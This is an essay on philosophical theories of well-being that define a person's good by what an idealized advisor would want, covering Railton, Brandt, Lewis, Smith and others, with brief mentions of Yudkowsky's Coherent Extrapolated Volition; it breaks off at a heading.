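# How much to idealize the advisor: thin and thick conditions on what a person would want for themselves

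## Why a person's good is tied to what an informed self would want

A theory of well-being explains what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Philosophers also call this a person's good, or non-moral good, to distinguish it from how that person ought to treat others. One large family of theories explains the good through desire. In the simplest version, people benefit when they get what they want. Heathwood (2014) reports in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that some writers think the desire approach is now the leading view among economists and philosophers. It is appealing because it would be strange if someone could benefit from things she doesn't care about and never will.

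The simplest version has trouble with mistaken beliefs. A woman wants to drink a glass of clear liquid that she thinks is water, but it is bleach, and drinking it would be terrible for her. The example comes from an essay co-written by crazy88, a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong. *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert 2016) discusses an older, similar example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which someone who wants a gin and tonic is about to drink from a glass of petrol.

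A thirsty woman who wants to drink from a glass, not knowing that it contains bleach, wants its contents only as a means to quenching her thirst. A desire theorist could set her case aside by counting only what people desire for its own sake. But ignorance can distort those desires too. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Ignorance can also prevent a desire from forming, as when a man who has never tasted pineapple does not want it, though he would love it. Heathwood argues that such cases don't require giving up actual desires as the basis of a person's good, because satisfying an actual desire may be good in itself and still bad overall if it frustrates many other desires later. Most theorists in this tradition instead look to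 what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts. Once the thirsty woman knows what is in the glass, she no longer wants to drink from it, but she still wants water.

### Taking advice instead of following an example

Copying one's fully informed self can leave out things that are good for one. In an example from crazy88, a man wants to see a film tonight but does not know when the showings begin. Looking up the times is clearly good for him, but his fully informed self already knows them and has no wish to look them up. If the man's good consisted in whatever his informed self wants for himself, it would not include checking the listings.

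The problem extends well beyond cinemas. Some things are worth doing only because a person is ignorant or muddled, such as asking a doctor, taking a class or sleeping on a decision. Someone who is neither would not want to do them. Philosophers call this error the conditional fallacy. It occurs when someone tries to explain something about a person by supposing a change in that person, and the change removes what they were trying to explain.

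The remedy is to ask the informed self instead what he wants for the man who does not know the times. He would want that man to look them up. Call the person as he is, whose good is in question, the actual self, and the improved version the advisor. Smith (2004), in *Ethics and the A Priori*, names the two approaches the example model and the advice model. On the example model, people should do what their improved selves would do in those selves' improved circumstances. On the advice model, people should do what their improved selves would want them to do in less than ideal circumstances.

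Tubert retells a case of Smith's that shows a wider gap between the models. A squash player is so humiliated and angry after a defeat that she wants to hit her opponent with her racquet. A perfectly rational version of her would walk over and shake hands, but if the actual player walks over, she will lose control and hit her opponent. An advisor who knows this wants her to leave the court and calm down. Smith is discussing reasons for action, not well-being, but the same point applies to well-being. In the cinema case, the actual self lacked only a fact. Good advice also has to allow for failings like the squash player's lack of self-control.

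### Sidgwick, Rawls and Harsanyi

The appeal to informed desire is much older than the separation of advisor from actual self. In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick started from Thomas Hobbes's view that each person calls good whatever he desires. Sidgwick replied that what a person desires is only "apparent good", which may disappoint him when he gets it. Knowing the consequences is not enough to prevent this. People drink champagne that they know will disagree with them, because they foresee the bad effects without feeling them in advance, so Sidgwick required a forecast that is emotional as well as intellectual. He also denied that a lack of later regret proves a choice was good, since some conduct changes the desires by which a person would judge it, and someone may live and die a "contented pig" when he might have been something better. He therefore defined a person's future good on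 the whole as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to him.

Sidgwick thought it odd to claim that people commonly mean anything as elaborate as his own formula when they talk of their good. He found it closer to common sense to include an implicit command of reason in the notion, so that a person's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. This version adds a standard that desires ought to meet, whereas the first refers only to actual or hypothetical facts.

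Rawls (1999) adopted the factual formula and applied it to whole plans of life in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. For Rawls, a person's real good is the plan they would choose, from among those consistent with the principles of rational choice, with full awareness of the relevant facts and after careful thought about the consequences. Someone who does their best with limited information follows a "subjectively rational" plan, and has nothing to reproach themselves with even if it turns out badly.

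The economist John Harsanyi reached a similar view in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He started from a principle he called preference autonomy, which holds that the ultimate criterion of what is good or bad for someone can only be that person's own wants and preferences. He also thought it obvious that people want things that are bad for them. To reconcile these claims, he distinguished manifest preferences from true preferences. Manifest preferences show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong passing emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The last condition would remove the squash player's rage, which even full information might not.

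### Four choices

Anyone who builds a theory of this kind has to answer four questions, and theorists who agree on one often disagree on another.

A theorist has to choose the idealization conditions, which are the ways the advisor improves on the actual self. Sidgwick added vivid foresight, and Harsanyi added care and composure. Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) added full information and instrumental rationality, the ability to choose effective means to one's ends. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal about what goal to give a very powerful AI, went much further, adding quicker thought, a character closer to the one a person wishes to have, and a longer time growing up with others.

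Something about the person must also stay the same in the advisor, or the advisor would be a different person. One candidate is the person's constitution, the physical and psychological makeup that includes tastes, capacities and dispositions to desire. The theorist may leave it unchanged in the advisor or allow it to change. If it changes, the advisor must still take account of the constitution the actual self has today. Heathwood quotes James Griffin's point that serving him caviar now does him no favour, even if he would want it after training his palate. But the advisor cannot treat every present desire as fixed, or she would have to make allowance for the wish to drink from the glass of bleach. Under Tubert's rule, the advisor should accept desires that rest on no other desire, such as a sudden craving for pickles, and examine those that depend on others through reasoning, such as the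 wish to take a particular bus because it goes to the beach.

We can ask the advisor what she wants for the actual self as she looks on from outside, or what she would want if she were about to take the actual self's place. Railton chose the second wording. His advisor already has all the information and so has no use for more, but he may still want himself to want more if he were to take the place of his less informed self. The difference in wording matters if, as Heathwood warns, an advisor might look down on the actual self's ignorance and poor taste and wish that person ill.

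The remaining choice is whether the advisor's wish makes a thing good for the actual self or only indicates that it is good. This choice is easy to overlook because both options can imply that the same things are good in every ordinary case.

### Wishes that constitute a good and wishes that indicate it

An advisor's wish might constitute what is good for a person, as votes constitute a candidate's win, or only indicate it, as an opinion poll indicates who will win. The votes make one candidate the winner, and there is no further fact about who really won. A poll, however reliable, is wrong if it disagrees with the result. If the wish constitutes the good, water is good for the thirsty woman because her advisor wants her to have it. If the wish only indicates the good, her advisor wants her to have water because it is good for her, and the advisor is unusually well placed to notice this.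 Sobel draws the same distinction when he defines subjective accounts of well-being as those on which the right sort of desire grounds what is good for a person and does not merely track it.

Heathwood describes how economists moved from one view to the other. Early welfare economists such as A. C. Pigou thought that welfare consists in states of consciousness and used desires, expressed through money, as an indirect measure of them. Later economists took welfare to be the satisfaction of preferences itself.

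If the advisor's wish constitutes the person's good, an advisor who meets the stated conditions cannot be mistaken, however peculiar her wish. If the wish only indicates his good, she can be mistaken, and we may reasonably distrust a peculiar wish. The two views also differ when two advisors, each an equally faithful improvement of the same person, want opposite things for him. On the constitutive view, there may be no fact about which is better for him. On the indicative view, there is still a fact, but the advisors' wishes are unclear evidence of it.

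The two views also justify the idealization conditions differently. An indicative theorist can defend a condition by arguing that it makes the advisor more reliable, but must then explain what the good is apart from the advisor. A constitutive theorist does not have to explain this, but cannot appeal to reliability, because on this view there is no independent good for the advisor to be reliable about. The choice of these conditions over others therefore needs a different defence, and some critics doubt that one exists.

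On Railton's account, facts about a person and their circumstances (existing tastes, the ability to acquire new ones, the effects of this or that course) make a claim about that person's good true. He calls these facts the reduction basis. The advisor's wanting something for the person indicates that it is good for them but does not make it so. Similarly, Railton says, a perfectly informed observer might assign a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium, and the physical facts would explain that judgment, not the reverse. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, accordingly reads Railton as holding that natural facts, independent of anyone's opinion, constitute a person's good. Railton still needs the advisor, because he picks out the relevant facts as the ones the advisor would draw on. He suggests that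 a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs could eventually make the imaginary advisor unnecessary.

crazy88 draws the same distinction between philosophers' advisor theories and Yudkowsky's proposal as it applies to a single person. A philosophical definition of a person's good has to give a clear and plausible answer in every possible case. Yudkowsky's procedure is meant to help an AI find out what is good for someone, so reasonable accuracy may be enough. In a comment on crazy88's essay, Yudkowsky illustrates the method with the glass of bleach. An accurate model of the woman's decisions predicts that she will drink it. If the AI can separate her values from her beliefs, it can replace her beliefs with its own better ones and run the model again. The corrected model predicts that she would choose water.

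### Thin and thick conditions

The additions that theorists propose lie along a range, and it helps to name the two ends. Thin conditions give the advisor full information and freedom from errors of reasoning about means, and leave the person's constitution alone. Thick conditions include all of that and also change the person, for instance by making her more intelligent, improving her character, or letting her grow up further among other people. (The words have no connection with what ethicists call "thick concepts", such as cruelty or courage.)

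A man may resent his brother and wish that he did not. This wish is a second-order desire, meaning a desire about one of his own desires or attitudes. A thin advisor is an improved version of the man who knows everything about the quarrel, including how each brother remembers it, but may still resent his brother. This advisor might want him to stay away from the brother's wedding, where the man would be miserable. A thick advisor also has the facts right, but has become the person the man wishes to be and no longer resents his brother, so this advisor might well want him to go.

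One test of which conditions to accept is determinacy, meaning whether the conditions, together with the facts about the person, settle what the advisor would want. Rawls assumed, for simplicity, that a person would choose exactly one plan. Railton did not require this, because an advisor who finds several lives equally good for the actual self has still given an answer. He called that outcome pluralist, not problematic. The conditions fail the test if nothing settles which wishes the advisor ends up with, as might happen if her wishes depended on the order in which she learned the facts.

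The other test is whether the advisor's wishes are still the person's own. It comes from the idea that first made desire theories attractive. Connie Rosati, a critic of full-information theories, argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, according to a review by Norlin (1995). Railton accepts a qualified version of this. In a passage Heathwood quotes, he says that the good must have some connection with what the person would find attractive, at least if he were rational and aware. How much this qualification allows depends on how much "rational and aware" requires. The woman with the glass passes the test easily, since she would want what her advisor wants for her as soon as she heard what is in it. The man with the brother may hear every fact his thick advisor knows and still not want to go to the wedding.

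## Railton's advisor: full information and instrumental rationality

The man's thin advisor, who knows everything about the quarrel and may still resent his brother, is close to the one Railton describes. Railton needs this advisor for a larger project. In *Facts and Values* (1986), he set out to close the gap that many philosophers see between facts and values, and chose to "harden up values" instead of softening up facts. He wanted to show that a person's good is a matter of fact that ordinary inquiry can discover. In *Moral Realism*, from the same year, he set two requirements for this. The first, which he called independence, is that what is good for someone must be so whether or not anyone thinks it is, or even has good reason to think so. The second, which he called feedback, is that it must affect people, so that contact with it shapes what they perceive, think and do.

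### From wants to objective interests

Railton starts with a person's subjective interests, which are their wants or desires, conscious or unconscious. He compares them to the sweetness of sugar. Sugar tastes sweet because of facts about the sugar, the taster and the circumstances of the tasting. Similarly, people want things because of facts about the things, their own makeup and their surroundings. These facts are the reduction basis of the taste or the want. They are objective, but Railton does not equate a person's good with whatever they lead the person to want, because people often want things out of ignorance, confusion or haste. If knowing a thing better would make me wish I had never sought it, my wanting it now is little reason to seek it.

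Railton therefore imagines giving an actual individual, A, "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers" and full information about A's body, mind, capacities, circumstances and history, including the laws that govern them. The result is A+, the advisor, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and whose instrumental rationality has no defect.

The advisor needs extra cognitive powers because, as Shemmer (2011) points out in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, someone who cannot understand or process information will not learn from it, however much he receives. But these powers also widen the gap between what the advisor wants for himself and what suits the actual self. In Shemmer's example, an uneducated labourer's informed self has learned mathematics and enjoyed proving complicated theorems. That self's desire to tackle a hard problem has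 little bearing on what would make the labourer's life go well.

So Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. The answer gives A's objectified subjective interests. These have a reduction basis too, the facts about A and A's circumstances that A+ would draw on, and when such facts hold, A has an objective interest. Railton then defines a thing as non-morally good for A exactly when it would satisfy one of A's objective interests. He adds in a note that a thing is good for A at a given time only if the reduction basis exists at that time, so a person's good can change as the person changes. Because A+ can rank the things he would want in A's place, Railton can also distinguish *a* good for A, which counts in favour of an option, from *the* good for A, which is best on balance.

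The definition in *Facts and Values*, which Shemmer quotes, is shorter. A person's good "consists in what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he contemplated his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances and without cognitive error or lapses of instrumental rationality. This version does not mention extraordinary powers, though an ordinary mind could hardly hold so much information. More importantly, the words "consists in", taken alone, suggest that the advisor's wish makes a thing good, which is how *On the limits of idealized values* defines idealizing subjectivism. The longer treatment in *Moral Realism* is a safer guide to Railton's view, because there he addresses the matter directly and says that the reduction basis, not the advisor's wish, makes a thing good.

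### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country. He wants to settle his stomach and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. His advisor, Lonnie-Plus, can see that he is homesick and also dehydrated, which tourists often cannot detect in themselves. Milk is hard to digest and would make his stomach and his dehydration worse. Plenty of clear fluids would soon make him feel better and would even help with the homesickness. Lonnie-Plus might therefore want himself to want clear fluids instead of milk if he were in Lonnie's place.

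This advice depends on facts about Lonnie's body, such as his lack of water and the way his stomach handles milk. It also depends on facts about his mind. He longs for home, he would find clear liquids distasteful, and he can acquire certain new tastes. Lonnie-Plus knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find the liquids and has to count that against them. He may not replace Lonnie's tastes with better ones and advise the person who would result. A homesick traveller who digested milk easily and was not dehydrated might do well to drink the milk.

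Railton writes only that Lonnie-Plus "might" come to have this wish. The advice follows from the medical facts only if we also assume that Lonnie-Plus, imagining himself as Lonnie, would want to recover. Almost everyone wants that, so the assumption is easy to miss. Because we have assumed this end, we can learn from Lonnie's case how an advisor corrects a mistake about means, but much less about what the advisor does with ends.

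The example also shows how a person's good can explain things that happen to them. Tad, another traveller in the same state, wants clear liquids and drinks them. He perks up while Lonnie remains listless. Both men act on their wants, but Tad's wants fit his interests better. Their beliefs about their interests would not explain the difference, since Lonnie could have been convinced that milk was good for him and felt no better after drinking it.

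Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. He then notices a familiar 7-Up sign in a shop window, drinks several bottles because the taste consoles him, and feels much better the next morning. Over later trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he falls ill in this way, perhaps without ever knowing why they help. Railton calls this process the wants/interests mechanism. Through trial and error, people tend to keep the wants whose satisfaction turns out well. He claims only that the mechanism is roughly reliable. A person's wants may at any time differ widely from their interests, and many people live a normal life without recognizing some of their most fundamental interests. Lonnie gains his new desire because of how he is made and without any ideal reasoning, which matters for deciding what Railton leaves unchanged in the advisor.

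### What stays fixed

Railton explicitly gives A+ more information, greater cognitive and imaginative power, and flawless instrumental rationality. He does not give A+ a better character, a different upbringing or more refined tastes. The question he puts to A+ also concerns A's actual condition, including A's present limits and dislikes.

The added powers change the person's constitution, since capacities are part of it and A+ has capacities far beyond A's. Yudkowsky also makes the advisor think faster, but his advisor is no cleverer than Railton's, whose powers have no limit. Railton's conditions are thinner than Yudkowsky's because of what they do to the person's ends. Unlike Yudkowsky's, they do not bring the person's character closer to the one they wish to have.

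Railton does not say in *Moral Realism* whether new information may change a person's ends, and many readers infer that it may not. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* reports Rosati's objection that the full-information account identifies a person with her current motivational system, and so cannot properly address questions about what kind of person to be. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*, a 2007 blog post, argues that the advisor cannot revise any of A's ultimate ends, because he gains only information and instrumental rationality. The post then asks why Railton needs an advisor at all, since he could simply say that A's good is whatever would in fact best fulfil A's ultimate desires.

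A commenter on the post replies that a flood of new information is as likely as anything to change what someone wants for its own sake. The blogger answers that Railton, when asked, had said much the same. This report is second-hand, but *Moral Realism* offers better evidence for the commenter's reading. Railton describes a person who becomes convinced that full reflection would not support one of her desires, and then feels that this counts against acting on it. He allows that perhaps neither reason nor logic requires this adjustment. The change may be "merely psychological", and he holds that naturalistic theories of value take such psychological phenomena as basic. He also counts Lonnie's ability to acquire new tastes among the facts that determine Lonnie's good.

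The most plausible reading, then, is that the person's dispositions stay fixed while their current ends can change. A passage that the blogger quotes from a different essay by Railton, *Taste and Value*, supports this. Railton imagines being a fool with no desire for a more reflective, Socratic life. Information about that life could engage him only if it aroused some positive feeling he already had the potential for. Learning facts could therefore give the fool a new end, but only one he was already disposed to have.

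On this reading the advisor is useful, because a list of the fool's present desires would never reveal that he could come to love reflection. But the reading also allows some strange ends. The blogger supposes that, through some quirk of human psychology, learning all the facts about snails would cause people to form an ultimate desire to count blades of grass. He denies that this desire would have any authority, since it would have a cause but no rational basis. He would admit a new end only if it followed rationally from the new information, and instrumental rationality cannot provide that connection. The commenter, who sees a resemblance to an objection by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, makes two replies. A defender could accept that counting grass would be good for creatures with such a psychology and add that we have little reason to think we are like them. Or the advisor, knowing how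 the desire arose, might have other desires that override it. The second reply works only for a person who minds having desires with such odd causes, and Railton's conditions do not guarantee that anyone would mind.

### When the improvement disturbs the desires

In a note, Railton raises a different worry, that giving someone the information and powers needed to correct their wants may change the wants one hoped to discover. The advisor may be psychologically unable to set aside the desires he has in his own, much better informed situation. Railton compares this to surveying preferences, where merely reflecting on what one prefers can change one's answer. He does not think such interference justifies scepticism about people's interests, but he says it calls for caution and a "perturbation theory".

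The blog post gives an example from a class discussion. Suppose A's strongest desire is never to become less intelligent than he was before, and he would rather die than let that happen. A+ shares this desire. But for A+, moving into A's condition would mean a catastrophic loss of intelligence, so if he were in A's place, he would want to die. That is terrible advice for A, who has not lost any intelligence. The desire involves a comparison with one's own past, and A+ has used his own past instead of A's.

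The blogger reports two repairs that Liz Harman suggested in the same discussion. The first is to read the desire as always referring to A's actual level of intelligence, so that A+ wants only to be no less intelligent than A. The second, which the blogger prefers and may have partly reconstructed, is for A+ to say what he wants supposing that he is, and always has been, in A's condition. He can still use everything he knows, as long as he doesn't conclude that he would know it as A.

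Either repair deals with this case because we know that A has not declined, so we can see what went wrong. Other disturbances are harder to correct. If an advisor's contempt for ignorance affects what he wants for A, it is unclear how much to discount his advice. Railton's talk of measurement fits his view that the reduction basis, not the advisor's wish, makes something good for A, because a disturbed wish can then be a faulty reading. But he also identifies the relevant facts as those A+ would draw on, and a disturbed A+ might draw on the wrong ones. Any theory of perturbation would therefore need an independent way to recognize an undisturbed advisor. The problem probably gets worse as a theorist adds conditions, because each change gives the advisor more reactions to put aside.

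### The case for stopping here

The best argument for keeping to Railton's conditions, which require knowledge and skill in choosing means, is that they do not depend on any prior view about which ends are good. Railton understands rationality as efficiency relative to an agent's own beliefs and desires, so two people with opposite ends can be equally rational. He calls this instrumental conception, for all its faults, our clearest notion of what it is to have reasons to act. He adds that anyone can see why advancing one's ends counts in favour of an act. If a theorist also required the advisor to have a good character, she would have to say which characters are good, and her account of a person's good would rest on values she had already assumed. Even the thin conditions need some defence, and David Enoch, whose argument Sobel discusses, denies that desire theorists can give one.

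Railton's conditions also address the doubts that lead people to reflect on their desires. Someone who wonders whether something she wants is good for her typically suspects that she knows too little, or that a few striking features have captivated her. If she learned that, with full information and rationality, she would still want her actual self to want it, her doubt would presumably weaken. If she learned the opposite, her doubt would grow, and she would have a consideration against the desire even if it persisted. An advisor with a nobler character would not answer her doubt in the same way, because she could reply that the advice might suit a nobler person rather than her.

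Railton requires that a person's good connect with what would attract them. In *Facts and Values* he called a conception of someone's good without this connection "intolerably alienated". Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* treats the passage as the influential statement of what philosophers now call the alienation constraint, and notes that many of them accept the constraint but disagree about what it requires. Gentzler takes the engagement Railton meant to be a kind of motivational attraction. The thin conditions do not guarantee this attraction. Rosati doubts that a person must care what such an altered version of herself would want for her, and Shemmer objects that the advisor has no stated standard for adapting his wants to the actual self.

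Railton's account also makes a person's good depend on familiar kinds of facts, such as those about dehydration, digestion and taste that physiology and psychology already study. He accepts that human value exists only because humans do, but denies that this makes it a matter of opinion. Our past choices shape our interests much as they shape our weight or income, through their actual effects rather than the ones we wanted. Interests can also be useful in explanation even if they can be traced to simpler facts. Chemists still explain compounds by valence, the capacity of atoms to combine, although physicists can account for valence in terms of atomic structure.

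Railton predicts from his account, with qualifications, that people will usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do, and will get better at it with experience. He also predicts that they will agree more about what is desirable in areas where they are most alike, such as basic motives. He says he can't declare these predictions correct, though they fit widely held views. This fit gives his theory only modest support, since a hedonist, who holds that only pleasure is good for people, could make the same predictions.

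### Objective interests in repulsive things

Because Railton puts no values into the conditions, he cannot rule out unpleasant results. In another note he concedes that some people, given their nature and circumstances, may have objective interests in things that others find wrong or repulsive. He thinks we can explain much of our objection to these things without denying that they are good for the person. A cruel pursuit may be good for a cruel man and still be morally bad, and a philistine pastime may be good for someone and have no aesthetic value. Railton prefers these more specific criticisms to the claim that such ends could never be part of anyone's good. He thinks it would be wishful thinking to deny in advance that some people might need unappetizing things to flourish.

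The concession is easier to accept because the theory concerns only non-moral good, so a person can have an interest in cruelty without being morally permitted to act on it. Railton's explanation is less helpful with harmless but pointless ends, such as counting blades of grass. A moral objection hardly applies there, and an aesthetic one seems irrelevant. Anyone who still thinks a life of counting grass would be a poor one for the person living it disagrees with Railton about well-being itself. Such a critic might want to add conditions that remove the desire, but would first have to explain what is wrong with it.

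### Zhuang's argument about intrinsic interests

If counting grass is good for the grass-counter at all, it is good for its own sake. Railton calls something intrinsically good for A when it is in A's objective interest without reference to any other objective interest. Zhuang argues that Railton's account fails for intrinsic goods. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie only as a means to health, so his case does not test the account on such goods.

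Zhuang's own example is David, who is also miserable in a foreign country. He feels like turning on the radio, although there is only boring news, and does not know about a music festival near his apartment. Suppose listening to music is good for David in itself, so his advisor would want him to go to the festival. Can an observer who has only descriptive facts about David work out what the advisor would want?

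Zhuang says that if only the idealized David can tell, the account includes a personal desire that it doesn't explain. David's good then depends on what David thinks is good for him, which threatens to make the account circular. If an observer can tell, it might be because David is already a fan of music. But then his good depends on his present state of mind, which Zhuang thinks violates independence, and the explanation leaves out people who have never heard music and would love it. The observer might instead predict that David would become a fan if he had full information. Zhuang objects that some fans enjoy only the atmosphere of concerts. Zhuang's more serious objection is that the actual David may feel nothing about music now, so his idealized self's enthusiasm seems to give him no reason to go.

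Zhuang considers the reply that human beings share many intrinsic interests, which would let us predict what an advisor wants. He doubts that these interests are universal, and says that similarity would let us guess correctly but wouldn't explain how we could know. He thinks the same problem affects Lonnie's interest in health, but that we overlook it because we happen to share that interest.

The charge of circularity is weak. Railton's independence requirement allows a person to have interests that nobody has good reason to believe in, so an observer's ignorance does not show that there is no fact to know. David's good also rests on what he would want, not on what he thinks is good, and Railton explains wants by facts about a person's makeup, as he explains the taste of sugar. The complaint about David's present state of mind is no stronger. Railton requires a person's good to be independent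 of anyone's opinion about it, but not of the person's psychology. He lists Lonnie's tastes among the facts that determine Lonnie's good, along with Lonnie's ability to acquire tastes, which covers the case of a person who has never heard music.

Zhuang's point about the idealized David is more troublesome, although Railton can answer part of it. The advisor considers what he would want in David's actual condition. If David would be bored at the festival and could never come to enjoy music, a fully informed advisor knows this and need not want him to go. But David may feel nothing for music now and still be capable of loving it. Lonnie already wants his stomach to settle, and he can learn that clear liquids will do this. David can't be given a similar explanation, because loving music for its own sake would be a new end for him. He might go to the festival hoping to cheer himself up, but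 then he would be treating the music as a means.

Railton can say only that David would probably feel some pull if he became vividly convinced of what his advisor wants for him. This is a claim about human psychology, and it is weaker than the normative reason that Zhuang thinks the account must supply. Zhuang concludes that the current version of the analysis fails to connect the empirical with the normative, but he leaves open that a revised version might succeed. Thicker conditions would not obviously help. An advisor whose character had also changed might want things even further from anything David now feels, and David would have less reason to listen to him unless David himself hoped to change in that way.

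## Conditions between the two: Brandt, Lewis and Smith

Railton left it to psychology to settle whether learning the facts would give someone like David a new desire. Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, had already built a theory on the effect of learning facts on desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). David Lewis and Michael Smith later added other conditions to full information. None of the three changes the person as much as Yudkowsky does.

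### Brandt: ends that survive the facts

Brandt thought that we can criticize a desire only by showing what would become of it if evidence and logic influenced it as much as possible. He called the process of exposing desires to this influence cognitive psychotherapy. According to Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt defined it as confronting desires with relevant information "by repeatedly representing it", in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. The person only reflects on the available information. Brandt excluded influence by prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or artificially induced relaxation, because any of these might introduce someone else's values. Despite the name, this is not a school of therapy. Brandt noticed that many real therapies work partly by presenting facts to the patient, and he kept only that part.

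Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy or be produced by it, and irrational if it cannot survive clear and repeated judgments about established facts. He applied this test to intrinsic desires, which we have been calling ends. He defined these as desires that would persist if the person put all thought of consequences out of mind. He then proposed to replace the word "good" with "rationally desired".

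Brandt had in mind, among other desires, distastes that people absorb from their culture without any experience of the thing they dislike. A woman who grew up hearing that manual trades are beneath her might dislike the idea of becoming a plumber, quite apart from the pay or the hours, even though she knows that many plumbers enjoy their work. In cognitive psychotherapy she would call the facts to mind whenever she felt the distaste, picture a plumber's working day in detail, and remember where her distaste came from. If the distaste faded after enough of this, it was irrational; otherwise it was rational, and a career in plumbing might be bad for her.

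Here information acts on an end as a cause. The woman does not have to infer from the facts that she ought to feel differently, since repetition may simply wear the distaste away. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter critical of his theory, mainly objects that he confuses conditioning with deliberation, and so distinguishes psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. The objection recalls the imaginary people who come to want to count blades of grass after learning about snails. If cognitive psychotherapy would produce that desire in someone, Brandt has to call it rational. He can answer that he allows only facts and logic to influence desires, and that testing whether a desire responds to them properly would require a standard of proper response, which he has deliberately left out. This answer is consistent, but it does not show that "rational"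 is the right word for the resulting desires.

Brandt admitted that people learn some desires so firmly at an early age that they may resist extinction, and that these "qualify as rational". Sennett applies this to an alcoholic who cannot control his drinking even after losing his family, his job and his friends. His craving is rational on Brandt's definition, although it looks like a clear case of irrationality. Sennett says that insisting he has not really taken in the facts would be speculation or would beg the question.

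Sennett suggests dividing desires into three groups instead of two. Irrational desires are those that would change under cognitive psychotherapy, rational desires are those that would arise or grow stronger, and non-rational desires are those it would not affect. Brandt has no room for the last group because he counts every desire that is not irrational as rational. He could still say that drinking is bad for the alcoholic on balance, if the man's desires for his family and his work also survive and outweigh the craving. But cognitive psychotherapy removes whichever desires happen to be fragile, and there is little reason to expect that these are the ones a person would be better off without. The philosopher J. David Velleman also objects that its results may vary with how someone presents the facts.

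Brandt takes a person's desires one by one and asks which of them would remain after she has been through the process. He does not use an advisor in Railton's sense, because he never asks what the person who has been through it would want for the person who has not.

### Lewis: wanting to want

In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (2009) holds that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. On his account, to value a thing is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. A value is therefore something we would desire to desire if we imagined as fully as possible what it would be like.

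For Lewis, being acquainted with an option means knowing what it would be like to live through, not just knowing facts about it. A person can know this by imagining the option, without having lived through it. This adds little to what Railton's advisor already has. The more important difference is which of a person's attitudes count. Railton asks what the advisor would want his actual self to seek, whereas Lewis asks which desires people would want to have.

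The man who resents his brother and wishes he did not has no desire for his brother's company. Suppose he imagines as fully as he can what it would be like to enjoy that company again, with the teasing and the shared memories, and what it would be like to carry the grudge into old age. If he would then want to want his brother's company, it is a value by Lewis's definition, although he still does not want it. But he might instead realize that being close to his brother always meant taking orders from him, and stop wishing to be reconciled.

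Lewis's definition does not require the man's resentment to change, though the exercise may change it, as any vivid reflection may. Lewis goes by the man's wish about his resentment rather than by the resentment itself. Brandt would have asked whether the resentment could survive exposure to the facts. Philosophers dispute whether second-order desires deserve the priority Lewis gives them. As Sobel notes in his 2009 article, Smith argued that those who derive reasons from desires have no ground for preferring a second-order desire to a stronger one.

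Lewis also writes of what "we" would value, and he asks who "we" are. His definition gives an account of one person's good only if "we" means that person alone, as in the example. Lewis himself was analysing value in general. His paper was one of three in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989). The three contributors say they had discussed the subject so much that they sometimes could not tell whose idea was whose. Smith's paper concerns moral rightness, and he did not regard his theory as a rival to Lewis's.

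### Smith: an advisor whose desires hang together

Smith set out his conditions most fully in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He explains what a person has reason to do by what a fully rational version of that person would want them to do. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) lists the requirements for this advisor. The advisor has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Smith took these requirements from Bernard Williams, for whom correct deliberation includes using one's imagination and working out what an end amounts to, such as what would make for an entertaining evening. Smith added that the advisor must not suffer from depression, apathy or other debilitating states. The advisor must also care that his desires as a whole are coherent and justified.

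This concern for coherence distinguishes Smith's account from the others. *Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) quotes his claim that trying to justify our desires systematically is "by far the most important way" in which deliberation creates new ends and destroys old ones. The method resembles Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Smith's advisor does the same with desires, looking for more general ones that would make sense of the rest and giving up those that do not fit.

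In Hubin's example, two people want their friends to flourish but have no such desire about strangers. As they try to unify their desires, they look for a difference between friends and strangers that they would be willing to call relevant. They find none, and come to want everyone to flourish. They acquire this new end because their old ends looked arbitrary without it, not because they learned anything new about strangers.

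It is less clear why coherence makes desires better. Hubin imagines someone who wants to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. This person could make their desires more coherent by wanting all three berries and neither citrus fruit, but Hubin cannot see what mistake that would correct. Incoherence among beliefs is a sign that at least one is false, but desires are not true or false. Smith also cannot say that the more coherent set comes closer to what is really desirable, because he defines the desirable as what the idealized advisor would want.

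Smith has a reply in the case of tastes. He treats his preference for beer over wine as part of his circumstances, and agrees that if he preferred wine, the very good wine at the local bar would give him a reason to go there. Railton's advisor likewise took Lonnie's dislike of clear liquids as given. Smith recalls in a later paper that in *The Moral Problem* he expected the desires that make things desirable in a non-moral way to be variations on a desire to satisfy whatever desires one happens to have. If so, his advisor would mostly leave a person's tastes alone and apply the demand for unity to more serious matters. This still requires deciding which preferences are tastes.

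### Would rational advisors agree?

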